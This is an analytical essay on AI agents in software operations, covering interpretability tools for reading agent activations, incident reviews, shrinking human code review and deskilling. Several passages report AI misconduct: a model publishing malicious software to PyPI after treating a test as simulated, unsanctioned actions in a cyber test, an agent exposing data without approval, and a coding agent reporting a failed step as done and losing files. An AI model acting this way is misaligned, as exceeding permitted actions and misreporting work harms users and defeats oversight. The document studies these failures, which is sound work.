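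This is a clear improvement, but the investigators still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits investigators found. When they could search the documents about the invented study, a plain text search did well and the autoencoder added nothing.

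The investigators also knew that something was wrong with the target. A team that looks at a successful night has no such tip.

### Themes instead of details

Dubach (2026), an outside critic, accepted that the method works but complained that Anthropic's press release left out structural problems. Anthropic considers the most important limitation to be that the descriptions can be wrong. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which is not in the text. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

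Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared many such statements with the original texts. Statements about broad themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighboring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. For the on-call agent, repeated references to an unfinished backup would be worth following up, but a single statement that the backup was 94% complete would not be unless the log also showed it.

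This comparison covers only statements about the text. Nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's reasoning is true, and the error rate for such statements could be quite different. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may add a plausible inference to what the activation contains. But it has less to guess from than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation.

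Computation is another limit. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and the researchers consider the tool impractical for transcripts much longer than that. An agent's work on one incident can easily exceed this length, so a team would have to choose which moments to read. A map of past runs could help them choose by showing where the agent's behavior tends to vary.

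### Use on long agent runs

Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to much longer work in its September assessment of cybersecurity incidents, where each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, and it published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and the investigators wanted to know whether its activations indicated the same.

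The model explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool measured how closely an activation resembled the typical activation before a given word. It registered words of doubt, such as "perhaps," at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

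The investigators also questioned the model at many points in the transcript. In 4% of the answers in which it called its actions harmless, the descriptions consistently indicated that it was rationalizing. But the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize the text. Anthropic calls its interpretability results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Yet Anthropic admits in the same assessment that its first report on the incidents relied too much on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

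The wait before the restart would present the same difficulty. The agent had just read the words "backup running," so descriptions of its activations would probably mention a backup even if the backup had no influence on its decision to wait. To find out, the team could edit the description, as the researchers did with the rabbit, and see whether the agent still waits. It would be simpler to remove the line from the status result and rerun the agent, which requires no access to activations.

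These investigations concern harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) covers a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. It examines those nine transcripts. A Safety-II researcher would also want to know what happened in the other 34 runs, where the model apparently stayed within the test's scope.

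Interpretability teams also set their research priorities around failures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. By December, it had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team at Google DeepMind had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. These priorities are sensible, but with this focus, better tools for studying ordinary success will probably arrive as a by-product.

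One of Lindsey's reasons for the change, that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, also affects Safety-II. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, teams will learn less from reading traces each year and will increasingly need tools that work on activations.

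### Access to the activations

Most organizations that deploy an agent can't use these tools on it because they access the model through its developer's online service, which returns only text. The activations stay on the developer's computers. An autoencoder needs those activations, so even a complete record of what the agent read and wrote isn't enough.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to save the activations during the work. It can run the same model over the same text later and get essentially the same numbers, as long as it has kept the model and the complete text, including the reasoning trace. By contrast, a field missing from a log usually can't be recovered.

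The tools for such models are improving. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models and the code to train more. Most of the autoencoder training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, which a medium-sized company could afford to rent. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, and a public demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether a model's individual neurons can do a similar job without extra training. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

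Few operations teams have anyone who could use such tools well. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) said that almost no other developer could run an inquiry on the scale of Anthropic's, and most companies that deploy agents aren't AI developers.

A customer could ask the developer to examine a run. The developer would need the full transcript, which may contain confidential data, and it would be investigating its own product. It might agree after a serious incident, but is unlikely to do so for a six-minute wait that harmed nobody.

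### Whether the adjustment was wise

Suppose none of these obstacles applies to the on-call team. It runs an open-weight model, and the descriptions just before the agent set a timer repeatedly mention the risk of interrupting a backup. When the team edits the backup out of the activations, the agent restarts the database immediately. This would be better evidence of the cue than an engineer's memory of six quiet minutes.

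The tools might also reveal conflicting goals and rejected options. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42 and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions referred to the reward and to both odd and even answers, with no sign that the model had chosen yet. A log would have contained only the formula, the request and the number.

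These tools reveal much less about when an adjustment would fail. An activation comes from one moment of one run, so the team would still need to rerun the agent to learn what it does on a busy afternoon.

Even a complete account of the agent's reasons could leave the team with the wrong runbook. The agent may have waited because it learned in training that restarting a database during a backup ruins the backup. If this company's backup software resumes after a restart, the six-minute wait was unnecessary, even though the account of why the agent waited is accurate. Someone who knows the software would have to point that out.

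## How software teams learn when agents handle operations

Someone who could correct the team about its backup software probably learned how it behaves by being on call. Engineers in operations teams take turns being on call, and new ones usually shadow an experienced colleague first. After a serious failure, the team holds an incident review, also called a postmortem, to work out what happened. When agents take over the alerts, engineers have fewer of these chances to learn, and the reviews change too.

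### Partial knowledge and the incident review

*Winter storm STELLA*, a 2017 report by the SNAFUcatchers consortium, is the founding study of how software teams learn. The consortium's members were Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met in New York during the snowstorm that gave the report its name, and each company presented an incident that its engineers had contained.

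The report starts from the fact that nobody can see software running. Engineers see text and graphs on a screen and rely on a mental model for the rest. Each engineer's model covers only part of the system and goes out of date as the software changes. In a difficult incident, responders have to combine what they know and correct it as they go.

In one case, an engineer who wanted to set up a single test server changed the recipe that an automated tool used to build servers. The tool then began installing a new version of the web server software on several hundred machines, and the new version failed to start. The site stayed up because automatic updates were already broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version. The team might never have learned this without the review.

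SNAFUcatchers also describe how companies run these reviews. One or two experienced people collect logs and chat histories, interview the main participants, and present a rough timeline at a meeting of about an hour. The others, from 5 people to more than 50, add technical details and explain what they were thinking at the time. Someone often discovers that the system doesn't work the way they believed. One participant thought the group's real skill was updating its understanding, since nobody's understanding was ever complete.

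The reviews have many weaknesses. They concentrate on code and rarely cover staffing or pressure to deliver. Companies call them blameless, but often this means only that no one is punished. After an expensive failure, a review can become a staged event with carefully vetted statements. Few people read the finished reports.

In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) analyzed 13 incident reports and interviewed seven practitioners. The reports listed 50 lessons, 21 of which had no planned action. The lessons also depended on who attended the review, and one company held several reviews of the same incident with different people. Recording a lesson did not mean the organization had learned it. The paper opens with an anecdote about engineers who were tired of failures caused by configuration changes and spent a lunch designing a tool to prevent them, but five years later nobody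 had started building it.

### Few companies study quiet nights

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* observes that incidents often reveal how far a company's real state differs from what its leaders imagine. This is the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and software companies mostly look for it after something has failed.

In April 2026, Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, published *The normal work of creating reliability* on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He explains Safety-II and says he doesn't know of any reliability group at a technology company that studies normal work when nothing is going wrong. Such groups may exist without writing about what they do. Even the engineers who share Hollnagel's views mostly try to improve incident reviews. He thinks the closest thing to a study of everyday work is the shadowing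 that new employees do.

Hochstein gives practical reasons for this. Incidents get attention because they are troubling, and when every indicator is green, managers focus elsewhere. Engineers are also hard to observe because they do most of their work alone at a computer, so he suspects interviews would reveal more. A reader commented that successful work leaves nothing behind to study. For example, nobody records it when an engineer notices a problem at 2 p.m. and fixes it before it wakes someone at 2 a.m.

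Most companies that put an agent on call have no Safety-II program, but they do lose an informal substitute for one, because engineers used to learn what was normal by handling alerts themselves. The companies gain a log of every quiet night, which removes the obstacle that the reader described. But a team that never asked its engineers about uneventful nights has no habit that would lead it to read those logs.

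### An incident review with an agent among the responders

Suppose the on-call agent in the database example waits six minutes on a busy afternoon. Customers can't place orders, and an engineer restarts the database herself. The company holds a review.

The facilitator begins with the timeline, much of which already exists. In Anthropic's *Claude on call* (2026), the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, in a chat channel that everyone can see. It also wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one.

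Other companies' records may not mention the agent at all. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Sayali Patil, who built infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, describes an agent that restarted a group of servers because one service was slow. It didn't know that three other services were handling peak traffic and that a shared pool of database connections was 87% full. Requests flooded the recovering service, and the slowdown spread. Patil writes that companies record such events as a restart or an overloaded pool because they have no category for an agent's action. A facilitator therefore has to establish who or what issued each command. This is even harder for people outside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI, points out that incident reporting based on public data leaves out useful but sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning.

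The facilitator then holds interviews, in which responders normally explain what they were thinking. The facilitator can question the agent too, but its answers are only guesses to check. The people have more to offer, though some of the questions for them are now about the agent. The facilitator can ask the engineer when she noticed that the agent was already handling the alert, what she thought it was doing during the six minutes, and why she stepped in when she did. The person who gave the agent permission to restart databases should also be at the meeting.

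One decision in Malhotra's account deserves this kind of interview. At 10 p.m., a colleague reported that about 44 tests weren't running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, and said it was safe to switch the feature off again. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors were back to their normal level. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask what Malhotra checked before accepting the agent's advice, and what would have led Malhotra to reject it.

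Blame can distort these interviews in a new way. SNAFUcatchers note that "human error" is a convenient finding because it blames one person and clears the rest of the organization. "Agent error" could be even more convenient, because nobody has to face a colleague who made the mistake. Patil has seen reviews in which three teams argued over whether the agent or the infrastructure had failed. In the restart case, neither answer would explain why the agent had permission to restart servers without seeing the load on the rest of the system.

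The review also has to find out what surprised people, because surprise makes them correct their mental models. If an agent runs into an unexpected dependency at night and works around it, no person is surprised and nobody's understanding changes. Anthropic's agent is instructed to write up each incident in a file of lessons, which it reads before every investigation. One entry, which Malhotra calls a favorite, describes how Malhotra assumed something from a configuration file before checking the measurements. The lesson recorded there is to look at the data before forming a theory. That is a useful correction, but colleagues will benefit only if they read the file or the agent brings it up.

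The agent's own habits can also surprise engineers. In the database example, they may not learn that the agent waited on 400 earlier nights until they review an incident one afternoon.

Many review templates have a section on what went well. The reader who commented on Hochstein's post says nobody fills it out seriously and suggests asking what the on-call engineer already knew that let them finish in eight minutes.

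The same question applies to agents. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an incident that engineers and an AI system investigated at the same time. An AI-written database query had passed testing and review, then overloaded the live databases. The AI system found the cause in 8 minutes and the engineers in 28. Grafana Labs, which sells the system, emphasizes the 20 minutes saved. A review should also ask what made the fast diagnosis possible. Part of the answer here is that the system started immediately and pursued several theories at once.

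In other cases, an agent may succeed because of a person's knowledge. Anthropic's agent has a 617-line guide to one class of bug, which contains every step Malhotra takes in a typical investigation. Malhotra made the guide by working through an incident with the agent and then having the agent write down the steps. If the agent later solves a similar problem quickly, the guide is the likely reason, and reviewers who credit only the agent would miss it. The team could check by rerunning the investigation without the guide.

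### Reports written by language models

A review usually ends in a written report, which a language model can now produce in minutes. Hochstein, in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, argues that people should still write the report themselves. He does not object to using models for the tedious work of collecting evidence. But writing an explanation in their own words shows how well people understand what they are explaining, and a person who lets a model write the report skips this step.

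He also argues that errors in a report are hard to notice. Bad code fails a test, and a bad diagnosis doesn't end the incident, but a bad report has no immediate consequences. The model might invent a connection between two systems or leave out one that mattered, and it won't interview the people who were there. A reader who doesn't know the details will find the report plausible, and a company that adopted the tool to save effort is unlikely to spend much effort checking what it writes.

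Some evidence for this comes from inside an AI company. Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude running, discussed its use during incidents in a March 2026 talk at QCon London, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* According to daily.dev's summary, Claude's postmortems were readable but shallow and missed the true causes. During one investigation, it mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. Anthropic has released better models since then, so such mistakes may be rarer now. Fewer mistakes would weaken Hochstein's second argument but not his first, because a person who receives a perfect report still hasn't had to work out the explanation.

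A fluent summary may contain little information. For example, the summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated, describes a "rogue" agent that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, exposing sensitive data to employees for about two hours. It leaves out what the agent was responding to and what anyone believed at the time. The summary was probably written from news coverage, and a human author with the same material might have done no better.

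Human-written reports are a low standard for comparison. SNAFUcatchers mention organizations where a "postmortem" is one person filling in a template. One engineer whom Sillito and Pope interviewed found perhaps one report every two or three weeks worth reading, and didn't have time to look through the rest to find it. Both studies found that companies rarely compare incidents. A language model can read the whole archive and look for patterns, and Hochstein's arguments don't apply to this benefit.

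Teams can also partly make up for the lack of a test. The people who were present can correct a draft, and engineers can try to reproduce the failure it describes. Both take time, but less than writing the whole report. Teams could sensibly have the model assemble the timeline, with a link to the evidence for each entry, and have people do the interviews and write the explanation.

### Whether agents should respond first

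In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be first on call. He says companies designed on-call around the scarcity of human attention. They set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signals, such as a queue that is slightly longer than usual for the time of week. An agent can check thousands of these signals. In his proposal, the agent closes false alarms with its reasoning attached, investigates the rest, and calls a person only when it can't find or fix the problem. When it can, it proposes a code change, with evidence, for an engineer to approve or reject.

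Tane has a commercial interest in this idea, having built a company on it, but the argument about attention is good. It also fits Safety-II, because the weak signals are the small, frequent events that Hollnagel and colleagues want organizations to study. However, the engineers in the STELLA cases improved their understanding of their systems by searching for causes, following wrong leads and correcting themselves. Someone who only approves fixes does much less of this, and may eventually have little basis for judging the fixes.

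Tane suggests a two-week trial in which the agent analyzes a team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it. The team then counts how often the engineers concluded anything the agent didn't. The trial takes little effort and is worth doing, but an alert that everyone dismisses without reading is an easy test. The trial also measures only agreement, not what the engineers would have learned by investigating.

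Hochstein replied in August 2026 with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects that some companies will follow Tane's advice and that agents will fix many problems. He worries about complex incidents that agents try to fix but can't. By the time people get involved, the agents have made things worse, so people have to make sense of both the original fault and the attempted repairs. They may even have to contend with agents that keep making changes. Hochstein doubts that better models will help, because more capable agents may pursue their goals in ways that people find harder to anticipate.

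Part of this problem predates AI agents. SNAFUcatchers found that companies usually call in experts after the first responders have failed, and that the failed attempts have by then changed the situation. The expert needs to know what was happening before the trouble began, how it first appeared, what others have investigated and what their repairs did. An agent's log can provide much of this in more detail than a tired colleague could. But an agent that misunderstood what its repair did will pass on the mistake. In a case that Vanlightly describes, the coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, treated the attempt as successful and went on moving the user's files, which were lost. In a handover note, that agent would probably have reported that the folder existed.

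Practitioners report that agents sometimes help with incidents and sometimes hinder. Palcuie's abstract for QCon London (2026) describes a model that sometimes finds the problem before he can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior." Budichenko (2026) promised that *AI Agents for Incident Investigation*, a talk at the reliability engineering conference SREcon, would cover cases where agents speed up an investigation and cases where they give bad advice or waste time. *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops* (Redick, 2026) lists an "over-eager AI auto-remediator" among the things that can go wrong together in a major outage. None of these talks and product announcements establishes how often agents make incidents worse.

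Tane and Hochstein could both be right. A company's engineers could be woken at night far less often while its worst incidents become harder to handle. Many teams take a middle course. Slides from a 2025 conference, published by USENIX, recommend that agents only read data by default, and that any change require a preview, a stated reason and a person's confirmation. LeadDev recommends a shadow phase in which agents receive the same information as the engineers but don't apply fixes. This kind of shadowing teaches engineers how far to trust the agent, rather than teaching a newcomer the system.

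Giving agents read-only access prevents the failed repairs that Hochstein fears, but it doesn't keep people familiar with the system. SNAFUcatchers report that experts may need regular contact with a system to be useful as soon as an incident begins, and that some stay involved in everyday work for this reason. A team that lets agents make changes could at least require them to stop making changes when they call a person, so nobody has to diagnose a system that agents are still changing.

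### Whether code review still teaches

In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, Bird (2026) imagines an engineer woken by an alert at 3:47 a.m. in 2027. The operations agent has already tried to fix the problem and failed. Other agents wrote and released the code, and no human has read it.

Engineers also learn how their system works by reading colleagues' code. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and at least one colleague usually reads it and comments before it becomes part of the product. Reviewers catch mistakes and also learn what is changing.

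He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. Review changed as follows:

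| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, even though the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the number with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39). The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of commented pull requests per reviewer rose slightly, which roughly matches the steady median. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled.

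The change is much larger for the company as a whole. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of pull requests grew about 3.1 times, so the number without human review grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). Each reviewer may be learning as much as before, but the system changes three times as fast and contains more and more code that no reviewer has looked at. Authors might once have filled this gap, but they may not know a change well either if an AI wrote it.

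Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written pull requests were no more likely to need a quick bug fix. He and colleagues caution that these measures don't capture incidents or hard-to-maintain code. From a Safety-II point of view, the measures also don't show whether anybody could explain why the code works.

Reviewers still pay attention to AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to approve after the first human review. This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

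A larger dataset suggests that the decline isn't confined to AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The human review rate held steady at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for much of it. But human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use.

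The number of comments doesn't show whether people still learn from review, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment only on a variable's name. The Grafana query had passed what its author called a thorough review, yet the engineers on call spent most of their 28 minutes working out whether their own release had caused the problem. This one case proves little, because the reviewers may not have been the people on call. A company could get better evidence by picking recent changes at random and asking the people who approved them what each one does, what depends on it, and what they would check first if it failed at night.

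## What people stop knowing when AI does the frontline work

An engineer who knows that the backup software resumes after a restart has probably never written it down. She may not think of it as knowledge until a colleague suggests waiting for a backup to finish before restarting. If an AI agent handles the next thousand alerts, nobody may make that suggestion to her, and in a few years she may have left the company. How much the company then loses depends on how much of what she knew is also written down or known by others.

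### Where an organization keeps what it knows

In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described organizational memory as information from past decisions that affects present ones. In their account, which Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarizes, no central store holds this information. An organization keeps it in five places, which might look like this for the database team:

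| Place | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people remember and can do | An engineer knows that backups resume after a restart |
| Culture | Shared language and assumptions | Everyone treats a certain alert as noise |
| Transformations | Procedures and formal systems | The runbook |
| Structures | Roles and who deals with whom | One person schedules backups and another looks after the database |
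| Ecology | The physical workplace | Those two people sit near each other and talk |

The runbook stays the same when an agent takes over the alerts, so a manager who looks only at documents will think the company has lost nothing. The other four places depend much more on people doing the work or meeting one another. "Memory" is also a slightly misleading metaphor, because an organization doesn't have one mind, and the night shift may know something the day shift has never heard of.

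Some of what individuals know is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how. The fire commanders who struggled to name the cues behind their fastest decisions had the same difficulty.

Researchers use "tacit knowledge" both for skills that people have but can't describe and for facts that nobody has bothered to write down, such as the one about the backup software. A good interview can recover the facts, but people have to learn the skills from one another through practice, so a company can't save those skills by asking people to write documents before they leave.

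### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about software was of the second kind. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, justify each part of it, and see how best to change it.

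One of Naur's two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the code, full documentation, written discussions of the design and access to group A for advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that would have ruined the design and that ignored features the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

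Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need to change it and can't do it intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive only by working closely with people who already have the theory. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone.

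*Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory of a program they work on has to exist outside them, mainly in the code. One advantage is that people can inspect, run and test code, but not a theory in somebody's head. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues instead that good prose can convey a program's theory very effectively, and describes a way of writing programs as explanations with code embedded in them.

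Naur's "strictly impossible" is stronger than two anecdotes can support, and group B did produce a working compiler. But the argument for code mostly shows why it would be convenient for code to hold the whole theory, not that it can. Suppose someone writes a script that restarts the database only when no backup is running. A reader can see that the writer cared about backups, but not whether the writer considered other solutions, or that the rule became pointless when the company bought software that resumes interrupted backups by itself.

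### How the knowledge disappears

In an operations team, the loss would probably happen in five steps:

1. **Fewer people do the task.** The agent takes most of the alerts, so the company needs fewer engineers on call.
2. **Fewer people notice exceptions.** An engineer who opens the status page to look into one fault may see that the backups have run late all week. The agent may read the same line, but no person learns about it.
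3. **People tell fewer stories.** Nobody comes to lunch complaining about last night's backup, so the colleague who schedules backups doesn't hear that they cause trouble.
4. **Newcomers get less practice.** Agents tend to take over the easy alerts first, and newcomers used to learn on those.
5. **Nobody can judge the AI's work.** An engineer who has to approve the agent's plan has no experience of her own to compare it with.

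The savings from the first step appear immediately, while the last step may take years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained this delay in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the computer may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator takes over exactly when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual.

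Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge added that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would never have had. A company that puts an agent on call today is in the same position, since the people who supervise the agent learned by answering alerts themselves. The arrangement may work well for years, but the company will learn very little from that about how well it will work when their successors supervise the agent.

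Bainbridge also described knowledge that lasts only a few hours. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When the agent wakes an engineer at 3 a.m., the engineer has to decide what to do without that feel.

Watching the automation doesn't keep people knowledgeable. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Neither prepares them for a fault that nobody has imagined,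 so she wanted simulator training to teach general strategies.

### How fast organizations forget

Bainbridge's paper contains little data on how quickly people lose such knowledge. Economists and management researchers have estimated the rate from production records, mostly in work unrelated to automation.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published the best-known estimate in 1990. They studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. The yards became more productive as they built more ships, but their productivity depended much more on recent ships than on older ones, which suggests the yards were also losing knowledge. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year.

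In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) analyzed a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. The cost of making each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the knowledge from that experience depreciated quickly.

Studies of this kind use a simple model:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, λ is the share that survives from the month before, and q(t) is the new experience gained that month. Suppose that a team's engineers have long handled 100 alerts a month, and that λ is 0.75. The stock has settled at the level where each month's new experience exactly replaces what the team forgets:

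K = 100 / (1 − 0.75) = 400

Now an agent takes over 90 of the 100 alerts. After one month, the stock is 0.75 × 400 + 10 = 310. It continues to fall until it settles at 10 / (1 − 0.75) = 40, a tenth of where it began. The table shows this decline and, for comparison, what happens if the team keeps 95% of its knowledge each month:

| Months after the agent takes over | Knowledge left if λ = 0.75 | Knowledge left if λ = 0.95 |
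|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 96% |
| 3 | 48% | 87% |
| 6 | 26% | 76% |
| 12 | 13% | 59% |
| 24 | 10% | 36% |

At either rate, the team's knowledge eventually settles at 10% of its old level, as it would for any λ below 1, because the final level depends on how much experience the team gets. The rate of forgetting determines how long the team has before the loss becomes serious. With λ at 0.95, knowledge takes much longer than two years to settle. The team would still have most of its knowledge after a year, and a manager could easily conclude that the agent had caused no loss of knowledge.

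But the shipyard figure may be far too high. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used National Archives records to account for changes in what the yards were building. He estimated much less forgetting, and there may well have been none. If λ is 1, the team loses no knowledge when the agent arrives but learns more slowly from then on.

However, even engineers with perfect memories would have a λ below 1, because the software changes and their knowledge of it becomes outdated. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes roughly tripled in little more than a year. AI may therefore reduce both q and λ.

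The model also treats every alert as equally instructive. The ten that remain are presumably the ones the agent couldn't handle, and an engineer may learn more from one of those than from ten false alarms. But she would face them without having seen what an ordinary night looks like. The researchers also inferred knowledge from costs and output, which is reasonable for ships and pizzas. Recognizing an agent's bad decisions is a different kind of knowledge, and nobody has estimated λ for it.

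### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most direct evidence on whether people get worse at a task after working with AI comes from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. An AI system can process the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, the main type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

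*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so different patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

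| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting harm or learning.

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have been unaffected because the AI never improved their results and they may not have relied on it much.

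The Norwegian result also does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show whether their performance had changed.

In both countries, the endoscopists still performed every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. An engineer whose agent closes most alerts no longer does most of the task, so her skills could fade faster. Nobody has run the equivalent study with on-call engineers.

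### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The colonoscopy studies concern people who already had the skill. Two experiments this year tested whether programmers acquire one while an AI helps them.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers, to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half was allowed to consult an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

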